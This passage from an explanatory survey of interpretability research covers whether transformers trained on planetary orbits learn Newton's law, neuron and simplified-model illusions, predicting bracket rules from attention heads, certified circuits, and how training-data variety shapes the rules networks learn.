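where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the star and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With the correct force for 1% of the points in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They then used 9,000 simulated systems, plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems, and looked for a formula that described the predicted forces.

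### How symbolic regression finds a formula

Ordinary regression fits the numbers in a formula whose form the researcher has chosen. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. It builds expressions from variables, constants and operations such as multiplication or sine, then repeatedly changes and recombines the ones that fit best. With M symbols, there are M^L strings of length L, so the search can try only a tiny fraction of them.

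A longer formula can always fit at least as well, so the program also has to reward simplicity. PySR, the program used in these studies, divides the reduction in error by the increase in length compared with the next simpler candidate. For example:

| Formula | Length | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 10 | – |
| a/r | 3 | 8 | 2/2 = 1 |
| a/(r·r) | 5 | 0.1 | 7.9/2 = 3.95 |
| a/(r·r) + b·r | 9 | 0.09 | 0.01/4 = 0.0025 |

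The third formula is the best choice because its two extra symbols reduce the error a lot, while the four symbols added in the last formula barely reduce it further.

Vafa and colleagues ran PySR on five random samples of the transformer's predictions. It returned five formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
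| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

PySR found Newton's law in all five samples for the oracle. The oracle predicted each force from the two most similar states in the training data, so it did not contain the law either. The search can therefore recover the law from good enough predictions.

Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which is a single function. Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. The cosine of any number between −1 and 1 is at least 0.54, so the values of those three can vary by less than a factor of two, although the planets' masses alone varied by a factor of 10,000. More likely, no short formula described the predictions well, and the search returned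 a different poor fit each time. Showing that the network has five local laws would require defining where each one applies and showing that it predicts new outputs there.

The test is also harder than it looks, because the transformer needs a planet's mass to predict the force but cannot work it out from the positions. The planet's acceleration is F/m₂ = G·m₁/r², so its own mass cancels and has almost no effect on its path. The two known forces from each test system help, because they fix G·m₁·m₂ for that system. In a variant of the experiment, Vafa and colleagues also used pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. PySR then gave m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, so the missing mass cannot fully explain the error.

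In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the published transformer, the best linear direction in the learned vectors accounted for only about 86% of the variance in the true coordinate. A circular orbit mapped this way appears as four fuzzy clouds.

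To study this in a simpler case, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the unexplained share of the variance followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^1.33.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data.

Liu and colleagues call a poor spatial map a "deal breaker", because a network cannot compute a distance without positions. But they measured the map only along linear directions in the first layer's input. The transformer predicted positions extremely well, so it must have had access to them in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this form may have been non-linear.

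They then gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers. This preserves distances, but small errors build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and the predicted planets soon fall into the sun or fly away. To make the network tolerate such errors, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training. With this change and the best settings for each method, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

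Even this network did not seem to use forces when it could see the previous 100 positions. Linear probes recovered the lengths of the ellipse's axes and its orientation with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and a network can predict the next position by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

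Two positions are enough because Newton's law gives the acceleration, and the change in velocity follows from it. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + acceleration·Δt².

For example, suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where G times the star's mass is 1, and Δt = 0.2. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier and is now at (1, 0), where its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives (2 − 0.9801 − 0.04, 0.1987) = (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next position, and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse by geometry alone, so a network that sees only two has to use something equivalent to the acceleration.

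This works because G times the star's mass was 1 in all of Liu and colleagues' data. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the stars' masses varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions to infer how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not fine-tune the network to predict forces or run symbolic regression. It is unknown whether their network would pass the test that the earlier one failed.

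Their results do explain why a network might not learn forces. Training rewards accurate predictions, and the long context gave better ones because an ellipse fitted to many past positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

### Building in part of the answer

In an earlier project, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's law from 30 years of real observations of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a small network takes the displacement between the two and a learned number for each, and outputs a vector. The model adds up the vectors acting on a body and divides the sum by that body's learned number to get its acceleration.

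This structure contains a good deal of physics. Dividing by a learned number makes that number act as a mass, in line with Newton's second law, F = ma. The vectors for the two bodies in a pair are equal and opposite, as his third law requires. Because the network uses only displacements, the position of the whole system in space cannot affect the result. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the data randomly during training so that its orientation would not matter.

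The small network had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. PySR, searching with only the four basic arithmetic operations, found Newton's formula. The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average, and refitting them with the formula reduced the average error to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies with little influence on others, because a body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration.

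Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law without these assumptions. One component of their model could output only a force, so they knew where to search for the law. Vafa and colleagues used a transformer, which has no such component, so they had to fine-tune it to predict forces before they could look for a force law. The two results are compatible, but Lemos and colleagues' success is not evidence that a general-purpose network finds the law by itself.

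### What does fine-tuning reveal?

Vafa and colleagues say their method tests how a model learns, not what its fixed representations contain. They treat a trained network as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a function. This makes sense for networks that people mainly use as a starting point for other tasks. A physicist, for example, would get little help from a network that had learned Newton's laws but could not use them to predict forces.

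A poor score is weaker evidence that the network lacks a world model, because the fine-tuned network may use a feature that happens to fit the new examples, such as the last move, even when a correct board is also available. Scores depend on the fine-tuning procedure as well as the network. When the number of examples per dataset rose from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

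A fine-tuning test could distinguish the two-neuron network f from the four-neuron network g, even though their outputs are identical. It would be strange to say that only one of them had learned the original task.

Probes have the opposite weakness, because they can find information the network never uses. Editing the board in Othello-GPT avoids both problems for the original task, since the network's moves changed to fit the new board. Nobody in this debate has reported a comparable experiment for the orbit transformer, such as changing the represented distance and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

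Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of "world model". Li and colleagues mean an understandable model of the process that produced the sequences, and their evidence is that the network represents a state that affects its output. Vafa and colleagues mean a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them, and they test whether new learning follows those states. Othello-GPT can meet the first standard and a similar transformer can do badly on the second without contradiction. Liu and colleagues add that a world model should capture the mechanism that generates the data as well as predict accurately.

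Liu and colleagues' own "Newtonian" network only partly meets that last standard. It represents the pull of one star of fixed mass at a fixed point, which is a local case of Newton's law. The law also covers heavier stars, and planets that pull on each other, whose orbits are not exact ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would work better in unfamiliar conditions than one based on ellipses, but theirs could not account for a second star.

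## How can one test whether a regularity holds beyond the inputs where it was found?

Researchers have to test a regularity on inputs unlike those where they found it to learn where it stops holding. Two studies, one of a language model and one of networks trained on brackets and computer code, show that a regularity can look convincing until researchers do this.

### One neuron, three meanings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) investigated whether each number, which they call a neuron, stands for a concept. They ran BERT on a large set of sentences, picked a neuron, and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

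In a search of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most asked what a particular song meant, so it looked like a neuron for songs. When the search was repeated on the same network with sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

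Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the top ten or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons and in 14% of the random samples. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random mixtures of neurons showed patterns as often as single neurons, which suggests that the patterns have little to do with the neurons.

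Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors and form clusters, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to come from the same cluster and resemble each other. Each dataset fills a different region of the space, so it has different clusters at its edge. In the Quora data, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons.

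BERT does have a few global directions, whose meaning holds across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from group to group. In a single dataset, chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of the pairs of a word and a neuron. The trend appeared for 23% to 30% of pairs in any single dataset and for 1.9% in all four, where chance would produce almost none. More than nine tenths of the regularities found in any one dataset therefore did not hold in all four.

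### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often study a complicated network by replacing part of it with something simpler and analysing the replacement. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such replacements still match the original on new kinds of input.

They simplified attention heads. A head computes a vector called a query for the current position and a vector called a key for each earlier position, and it copies most from the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

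- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most.
- Clustering replaces each key and query with the nearest of a short list of typical ones.
- One-hot attention makes the head copy only from the best match.

One-hot attention needs no data. For the other two methods, they used keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences.

In one study, small transformers were trained to predict each closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. This requires finding the latest opening bracket that is still unmatched. A head in the second layer does this mainly by looking for a bracket at the right depth.

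When they reduced that head's keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four, the network's predictions still matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on strings whose sequence of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new sequences, the original network was still almost always right, but the simplified one deviated from it considerably. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original got about 75% of the brackets right. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified version did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

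The simplified head kept a prominent distinction, whether a depth is odd or even, but lost some of the finer differences between depths. It therefore tended to choose brackets whose depth was off by an even number. The finer differences probably matter little for familiar strings, so testing on those strings did not reveal the loss.

One-hot attention matched the original network in every test except the one with deeper nesting. It was slightly more accurate there, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the network handles deeper nesting.

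Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one head at a time and checked how often the predictions stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java, especially on words that had already appeared in the same piece of code. When they simplified a head that seems to copy such words, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code has other clues to which bracket comes next.

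A researcher could fit the simplification to a wider range of data, which Friedman and colleagues expect to help in some cases. But this only helps with the kinds of input the researcher thought to include, and the method may still drop a feature that matters but varies little.

### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

The researchers in both studies compared an interpretation with what they already knew the network did on the new inputs. Li and colleagues, who devised the puzzle with the equal-count and nested rules for brackets, attempted the harder task of predicting what each network would do with strings of a kind it had never seen. They examined the networks only on in-distribution strings. Unlike the inductive bias probe, their method requires no fine-tuning.

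In one experiment, researchers trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, all with at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. They then gave each network 1,000 strings that the equal-count rule accepts and the nested rule rejects. Sixty-six networks accepted every string. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected all of them.

Eighteen single-layer networks followed a third rule, accepting a string if and only if it began with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this rule in-distribution, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings that a network should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. An in-distribution accuracy test would not have revealed the rule, because the networks follow it only outside the training distribution.

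Li and colleagues examined the attention weights at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. A position violates the nested rule if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, as at the third and fourth positions of "()))". A head with weights of 0.10, 0.12, 0.35 and 0.40 on the four positions separates violations from the rest, since a threshold of 0.2 divides them. Li and colleagues called a head "hierarchical" if its weights on violations were either all higher or all lower than its weights on other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

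They predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nested rule, meaning it would reject more than half of the unseen strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, this prediction had a precision of 0.96. It identified 68% of the networks that followed the rule, and the rest had no detectable hierarchical head.

How a network was trained is also a clue to its rule. Li and colleagues therefore compared several predictors by how well they ranked nested networks above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

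| Information used | Networks held out at random | Networks with training settings held out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Weight decay is a training setting that pushes weights towards zero. If other networks with the same settings are available, the settings predict the rule a network learns better than its attention weights do. Examining the network's internals becomes more useful when the settings are new.

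### When a sign is not a cause

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks need these heads by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The effect depended on the type of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head always puts more weight on violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise puts more weight on the other positions.

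After the change, networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the unseen strings, as expected if those heads help apply the nested rule. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so they followed the rule better without their attention patterns, even though those patterns were a sign of the rule.

Li and colleagues got this result by sorting the heads by their behaviour on the unseen strings. When they sorted the heads by in-distribution behaviour, as they had for the prediction, the same change tended to make networks with either type of head reject fewer unseen strings. The results differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching in-distribution consistently favoured violations on the unseen strings. The heads that gave the best prediction therefore overlap only partly with the heads that worked against the rule.

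A barometer's needle predicts a storm but does not cause it. Falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so holding the needle still will not prevent the storm. Similarly, a network that follows the nested rule has to work out somewhere whether brackets close too early, and that information can then affect heads that the network does not need for its answer. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either by-products of this kind or heads that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

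The effect of ablation also depended on the inputs. Spreading the attention evenly had large effects on the unseen strings but lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Like some language models, the networks may have backup parts, which here work on familiar strings but fail on others. A head whose removal changes nothing on familiar inputs may therefore still matter on unfamiliar ones.

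Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. A network should turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but one that simply moves the first auxiliary verb will start the question with "Doesn't". Here the sign was an attention head that puts weight on the main verb's auxiliary. Removing these heads barely affected performance on this task.

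The prediction was also only modestly more precise than assuming that every network followed the correct rule. Its precision was 0.76, and it identified 85% of the networks that followed that rule. Since 59 of the 79 networks had such a head, these figures imply that about 53 followed the correct rule, so predicting it for all 79 would have given a precision of 0.67.

A sign of this kind is itself a regularity, and it may hold only for networks trained in similar ways. Li and colleagues could check it because they had hundreds of networks whose behaviour on unseen strings they could measure. Developers of a large language model usually have only a few comparable models, so they would have much less evidence that a given sign is reliable.

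### Circuits that survive resampling

A different set of examples may give a different circuit, so *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep only the components whose inclusion does not depend on a few of the examples.

One procedure starts with any method that selects components from a set of examples. It deletes each example with probability 0.6, runs the method on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions. A component stays in the circuit only if one can be confident that the method selects it in more than 95% of such runs.

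This gives a guarantee, and the reasoning is short. Suppose that somebody had used one different example. With a probability of 0.6, a run deletes that example anyway, and then the change makes no difference. The change can therefore affect at most 40% of runs, so a component that the method selects in more than 95% of them would still be selected in more than 55%, a majority. With two different examples, a run deletes both with a probability of only 0.36, and the same argument leaves just 31%. In general, for a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, the guarantee covers up to r changed examples, where r is the largest whole number with

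pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

Deleting more examples strengthens the guarantee. With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.95, it covers 59 changes, but each run uses only about one example in a hundred, so the original set has to be large.

Anani and colleagues tested circuits by switching off the rest of the network and measuring accuracy. They used ResNet-101, a network that classifies photographs, with one circuit for each kind of object, and GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with a name. They found the circuits using ordinary examples, then tested them on both ordinary and shifted ones. The brackets show the share of the network's neurons (for photographs) or connections (for names) that the circuit used.

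| Test | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ordinary (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| Photographs, shifted (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Photographs, shifted (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| Names, ordinary prompts | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| Names, shifted prompts | 98% | 99% (80%) | 100% (49%) |
| Harder names task, shifted prompts | 79% | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |

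The certified circuits were at least as accurate as the ordinary ones in every case, and usually much smaller. They often left out components that responded to surroundings. For example, the certified circuit for digital watches left out neurons that respond to hands and wrists. When the researchers searched for circuits again on shifted photographs, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their original versions than the ordinary ones did.

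The accuracy figures for photographs are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested the crocodile circuit only on photographs of crocodiles. A circuit that answered "crocodile" every time would have scored 100%. The whole network recognised only 7% of the objects in ImageNet-A, and an accurate description of the network should reproduce its failures. A circuit that gets 94% right may detect crocodiles well, but it is a poor description of what the network does with these photographs. One-hot attention on deeply nested brackets had the same fault to a lesser degree.

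The names task has less of this problem, because the whole model was also accurate on most prompts. The most accurate certified circuit for ordinary prompts used 13% of the connections, and the most accurate one for shifted prompts used 49%. The connections that suffice for ordinary prompts may therefore be only part of what the model needs for shifted ones, although the smaller circuit could have been nearly as accurate on shifted prompts. The guarantee does not settle this, because it covers changes to a few of the examples used in the search, not a new kind of prompt.

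### Proofs that cover every input

Even a wide range of tests leaves most inputs untried. If a task has few enough possible inputs, as addition modulo 113 does, researchers can try them all and so prove how accurate the network is. Li and colleagues' bracket networks read strings of even length up to 40. There are about 1.5 trillion such strings, so checking one network at a million strings per second would take 17 days. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10⁷⁰ possible prompts of 15 tokens, too many for any computer to check.

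A good description of a network can greatly shorten the proof that it is correct on every input. Take a network that adds modulo 7 by the Clock algorithm with three frequencies. The algorithm's formula gives the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5. The network's actual scores will differ slightly from these. If we can prove that the difference is always less than 1.75, the right answer always scores above 1.25 and every wrong answer below it. The network is then correct for all 49 pairs of numbers, and we don't need to run it on each one. This saves little computation for 49 pairs but a great deal for a task with billions of inputs.

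The hard part is proving the limit on the difference, which has to follow from the weights and allow for the worst case at each step of the calculation. If each of ten steps could shift a score by up to 0.2, the proof must allow for a total shift of 2. This is more than 1.75, so the proof fails, even if the shifts mostly cancel in practice and the network never makes a mistake. Large networks have far more steps, and researchers have nothing like the Clock formula for most of what these networks do. Many language tasks also lack an exact definition of the right answer, so it is unclear what one would prove.

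Proofs about circuits have similar limits. Anani and colleagues mention a method by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that proves a given circuit still matches its network when the input changes slightly. The method needs exact calculations, which restrict it to small networks and simple image datasets, such as handwritten digits.

### A test plan for one rule

When a rule can't be proved, the best alternative is an experiment that could show it to be wrong. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) show how to turn a vague claim into one that can be tested this way. They start with a claim that no experiment could refute, that neurons selective for one feature are the foundation of how networks function. They revise it to predict that removing neurons selective for, say, curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that accuracy will fall more when the removed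 neurons are more selective. They also state what should happen if the network instead spreads each feature over many neurons.

The names task can serve as an example. In the usual account of its circuit, GPT-2 Small detects the repeated name and suppresses it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that this depends on the prompt repeating the giver's name and mentioning the recipient's only once. It therefore proposes prompts that repeat the recipient's name as well. Suppose we test the rule "suppress the name that occurs most often" against a rival, "suppress the name that occurred last". The prompts begin "When John and Mary went to the store" and end "John gave a drink to", with extra sentences in between:

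| Extra sentences | Times John and Mary occur | Most frequent name suppressed | Last name suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 and 1 | Mary | Mary |
| "Mary was happy." | 2 and 2 | no prediction | Mary |
| "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." | 2 and 3 | John | Mary |

Ordinary prompts cannot separate the two rules, just as the training data in the bracket puzzle could not. The last row separates them completely.

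Before running the model, the researcher decides what will count as success, such as a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 prompts of each kind. With that many prompts, a measured precision of 0.95 has a margin of error of about 0.014. She uses names, objects and sentence templates that were not used to find the circuit. She also mentions the recipient first in half of the prompts, so that the order of the names cannot explain the result.

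If the model answers "John" to prompts like the last row, the frequency rule holds for them, even though the answer is wrong. If it answers "Mary", the rule is false for those prompts and at most describes ordinary ones. The rival rule would then have to be tested separately, on prompts in which the last name mentioned is not the giver's.

An answer of "Mary" would refute the rule but not necessarily the circuit, so she should next run the circuit alone on the same prompts. If it also produces "Mary", the circuit contains the right components but the description of what they do is wrong. If it produces "John", other parts of the model must be supplying the answer, and the circuit explains the model's behavior only on ordinary prompts. She should also repeat any patching or ablation on the new prompts, since ablation affected the bracket networks so differently on familiar and unfamiliar strings.

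The last step is to test the regularity in other networks. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it too, or whether it would reappear if they retrained GPT-2 Small from different random weights. The researcher would therefore run the same prompts on several models and report precision separately for each model and kind of prompt.

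## How do the training data decide which regularity is learned?

The bracket networks learned different rules because their training data fitted more than one. Even then, the data can make a network more likely to learn one rule than another. To study this effect, researchers train networks from scratch on datasets that differ in one respect and compare the rules they learn.

### Word order or sentence structure

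Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, a task Li and colleagues used alongside the bracket puzzle. The word-order rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the sentence-structure rule is to move the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Both rules give the correct question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but only the sentence-structure rule does for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". All the training questions were of the first kind. On the second kind, a network scores 100% if it follows the sentence-structure rule and 0% if it follows the word-order rule.

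The networks also had a second task, repeating a statement. Some statements were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in the first example. Others were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the second. Repeating a statement doesn't move any auxiliary, so these statements are consistent with both rules for questions. But they determined which rule the networks learned. Without centre-embedded statements, none of 50 networks with different random seeds learned the sentence-structure rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it.

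Qin and colleagues explain this by what predicting the next word requires. In a right-branching sentence, a verb's subject is usually close by, so the last few words are enough to predict the verb. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the network has to connect "does" to "unicorn" across a clause of varying length, which is easier if it represents the sentence's structure. It can then use that representation for questions too. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured only outputs, so they support it indirectly.

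In another task, networks changed verbs from the past tense to the present. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become "smiles", although the nearest noun, "peacocks", is plural. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on sentences like this one, which suggests that they mostly made the verb agree with the nearest noun. At 50%, most networks got both these sentences and centre-embedded ones right.

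### Runs that settle on neither rule

The researchers also mixed the two kinds of statement, in datasets of 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones sharply lowered the typical network's accuracy on the unseen kind of question. Networks trained with 99% right-branching statements consistently followed word order and scored 0% on these questions. When the researchers removed the last 1% of centre-embedded statements, accuracy rose to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing. Apparently a network applies even the wrong rule to a sentence structure only if it has seen some examples of that structure.

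Accuracy on the unseen questions could also swing during training, while the loss and the in-distribution accuracy stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes. For example, accuracies of 20%, 80%, 30% and 90% give changes of 60, 50 and 60 points, or 57 on average. Runs with small changes ended near 100% or near 0%, so they had settled on a rule. Large swings were more common when neither kind of statement dominated. With 10% right-branching statements, some seeds learned one rule, some learned the other, and some learned neither, all from the same data. Testing an unsteady run once therefore reveals little about what the network will do a few thousand steps later.

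Training can also be steady because the network has memorised particular sentence structures. Qin and colleagues varied the number of syntax trees, or diagrams of sentence structure, among the centre-embedded statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. With fewer than five trees, training was steady but the networks did not consistently follow either rule. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unsteady, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the sentence-structure rule.

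A network trained on statements that all had the same syntax tree applied the correct rule to questions with that tree or a similar one, and guessed on the rest. This regularity is local, and one can measure its regime by counting the edits that turn one tree into another.

The same pattern appeared for word order, where networks trained on the mixture with 1% centre-embedded statements committed to the word-order rule only if those 500 sentences had enough different syntax trees. Variety therefore helped networks learn a general rule, and the balance between the two kinds of statement determined which rule they learned.

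These networks had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues warn that the results may not hold at larger scale. They do cite experiments in which transformers first trained on ordinary text learned the sentence-structure rule for questions. This fits their account, because ordinary text includes centre-embedded sentences, but many other features of that text could have had the same effect.

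### How many tasks are enough?

Variety also matters for in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers prompts with up to 16 examples of the form

y = w·x + noise,

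where x and w are lists of eight numbers. Each w is a task, and the network has to predict each y from the earlier examples. In training, w always came from a fixed list of M tasks. The researchers then tested the network on new random values of w.

If the listed tasks are the only ones, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of them. The weight of each task is proportional to

exp(−E/2σ²),

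where E is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 here. If w can be any random list of numbers, the best estimate is ridge regression,

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y contain the examples and I is the identity matrix. Suppose that w is a single number, the list contains only 1 and −1, and x is 1 in every example. Leaving out the noise in the examples, the two formulas give:

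| Examples in the prompt | True w | Estimate from the list | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, from a listed task | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| one, from a new task | 2 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| four, from a new task | 2 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The list formula is better for listed tasks, but it cannot learn a new task, no matter how many examples it is given. It also gives the lowest possible training loss, so one might expect training to produce it.

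With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks learned the list formula. With more, they moved towards ridge regression and did better on new tasks than the list formula. To locate the switch, Raventós and colleagues trained networks on more sequences from the same tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the networks further from ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, it moved them closer, even though the list formula would have given a lower training loss.

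One possible explanation is that the network remembers so many tasks only vaguely. The researchers tested this by blurring the tasks in the list formula by the amount that helped most on new tasks, but the network still did better than the formula. Another possible explanation is undertraining, but when they trained a smaller network for four times as long, its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

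The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. Making the small network larger raised the threshold, while stronger weight decay lowered it but also somewhat reduced accuracy. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar transition, including in nonlinear regression, and treats task diversity separately from the number of tasks.

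Raventós and colleagues suggest that training on a moderate variety of tasks may likewise enable language models to solve new ones. But they note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, so their threshold can't be used to estimate how many tasks a language model would need.

### Four phases for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits behind such a switch. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K fixed Markov chains with ten states each. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They reproduced the four phases that Park, Lubana and colleagues had earlier found in such networks.

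A smaller example shows how the phases differ. Suppose two training chains each have two states, A and B. The first switches state with probability 0.9 at each step, and the second with probability 0.1. The prompt is A B A B A A B A B A. It has six As and four Bs, and a B follows four of the first five As.

| Phase | What the network does | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | uses how often each state occurs in the prompt | 0.4 |
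| G2 | uses what followed the current state earlier in the prompt | 0.8 |
| M1 | identifies the training chain from how often each state occurs | 0.5 |
| M2 | identifies the training chain from which state follows which | 0.9 |

Both training chains spend half their time in each state, so the network in phase M1 cannot tell them apart and averages 0.9 and 0.1. M2 is the best strategy if the prompt comes from one of the training chains. If the prompt comes from a new chain that moves from A to B with probability 0.8, G2 will predict this correctly given a long enough prompt, while M2 will still predict 0.9.

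### Two mechanisms

In phase G2, the network uses an induction head. The first attention layer records, at each position, the state just before it. The second layer finds the positions whose recorded state matches the current state and copies the states at those positions. In the example, these positions come just after an A and contain B, B, A, B and B, so the predicted probability of B is 0.8.

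In phase M2, the network uses what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer and MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the prompt:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).

The average, φ, is the task vector, and it indicates which training chain produced the prompt. The second MLP stores the chains' probabilities in its weights and combines φ with the current state to predict the next state. The vector λ cannot be a sum of one term for each state in the pair, because the average would then depend only on how often each state occurs, as in phase M1.

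Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by ablating one connection at a time. They also patched the task vector from one chain's sequence into a run on another chain's sequence, and the network then predicted with the first chain's probabilities. They replaced the attention layer's whole output, so they didn't have to search for a direction, the disputed step in distributed alignment search.

### What sets the boundaries between phases?

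All the networks started in phase G1. What happened next depended on the number of training chains:

| Number of chains | Order of phases |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | G1, M1, M2 |
| about 94 to about 7,000 | G1, G2, M2 |
| above about 7,000 | G1, G2 |

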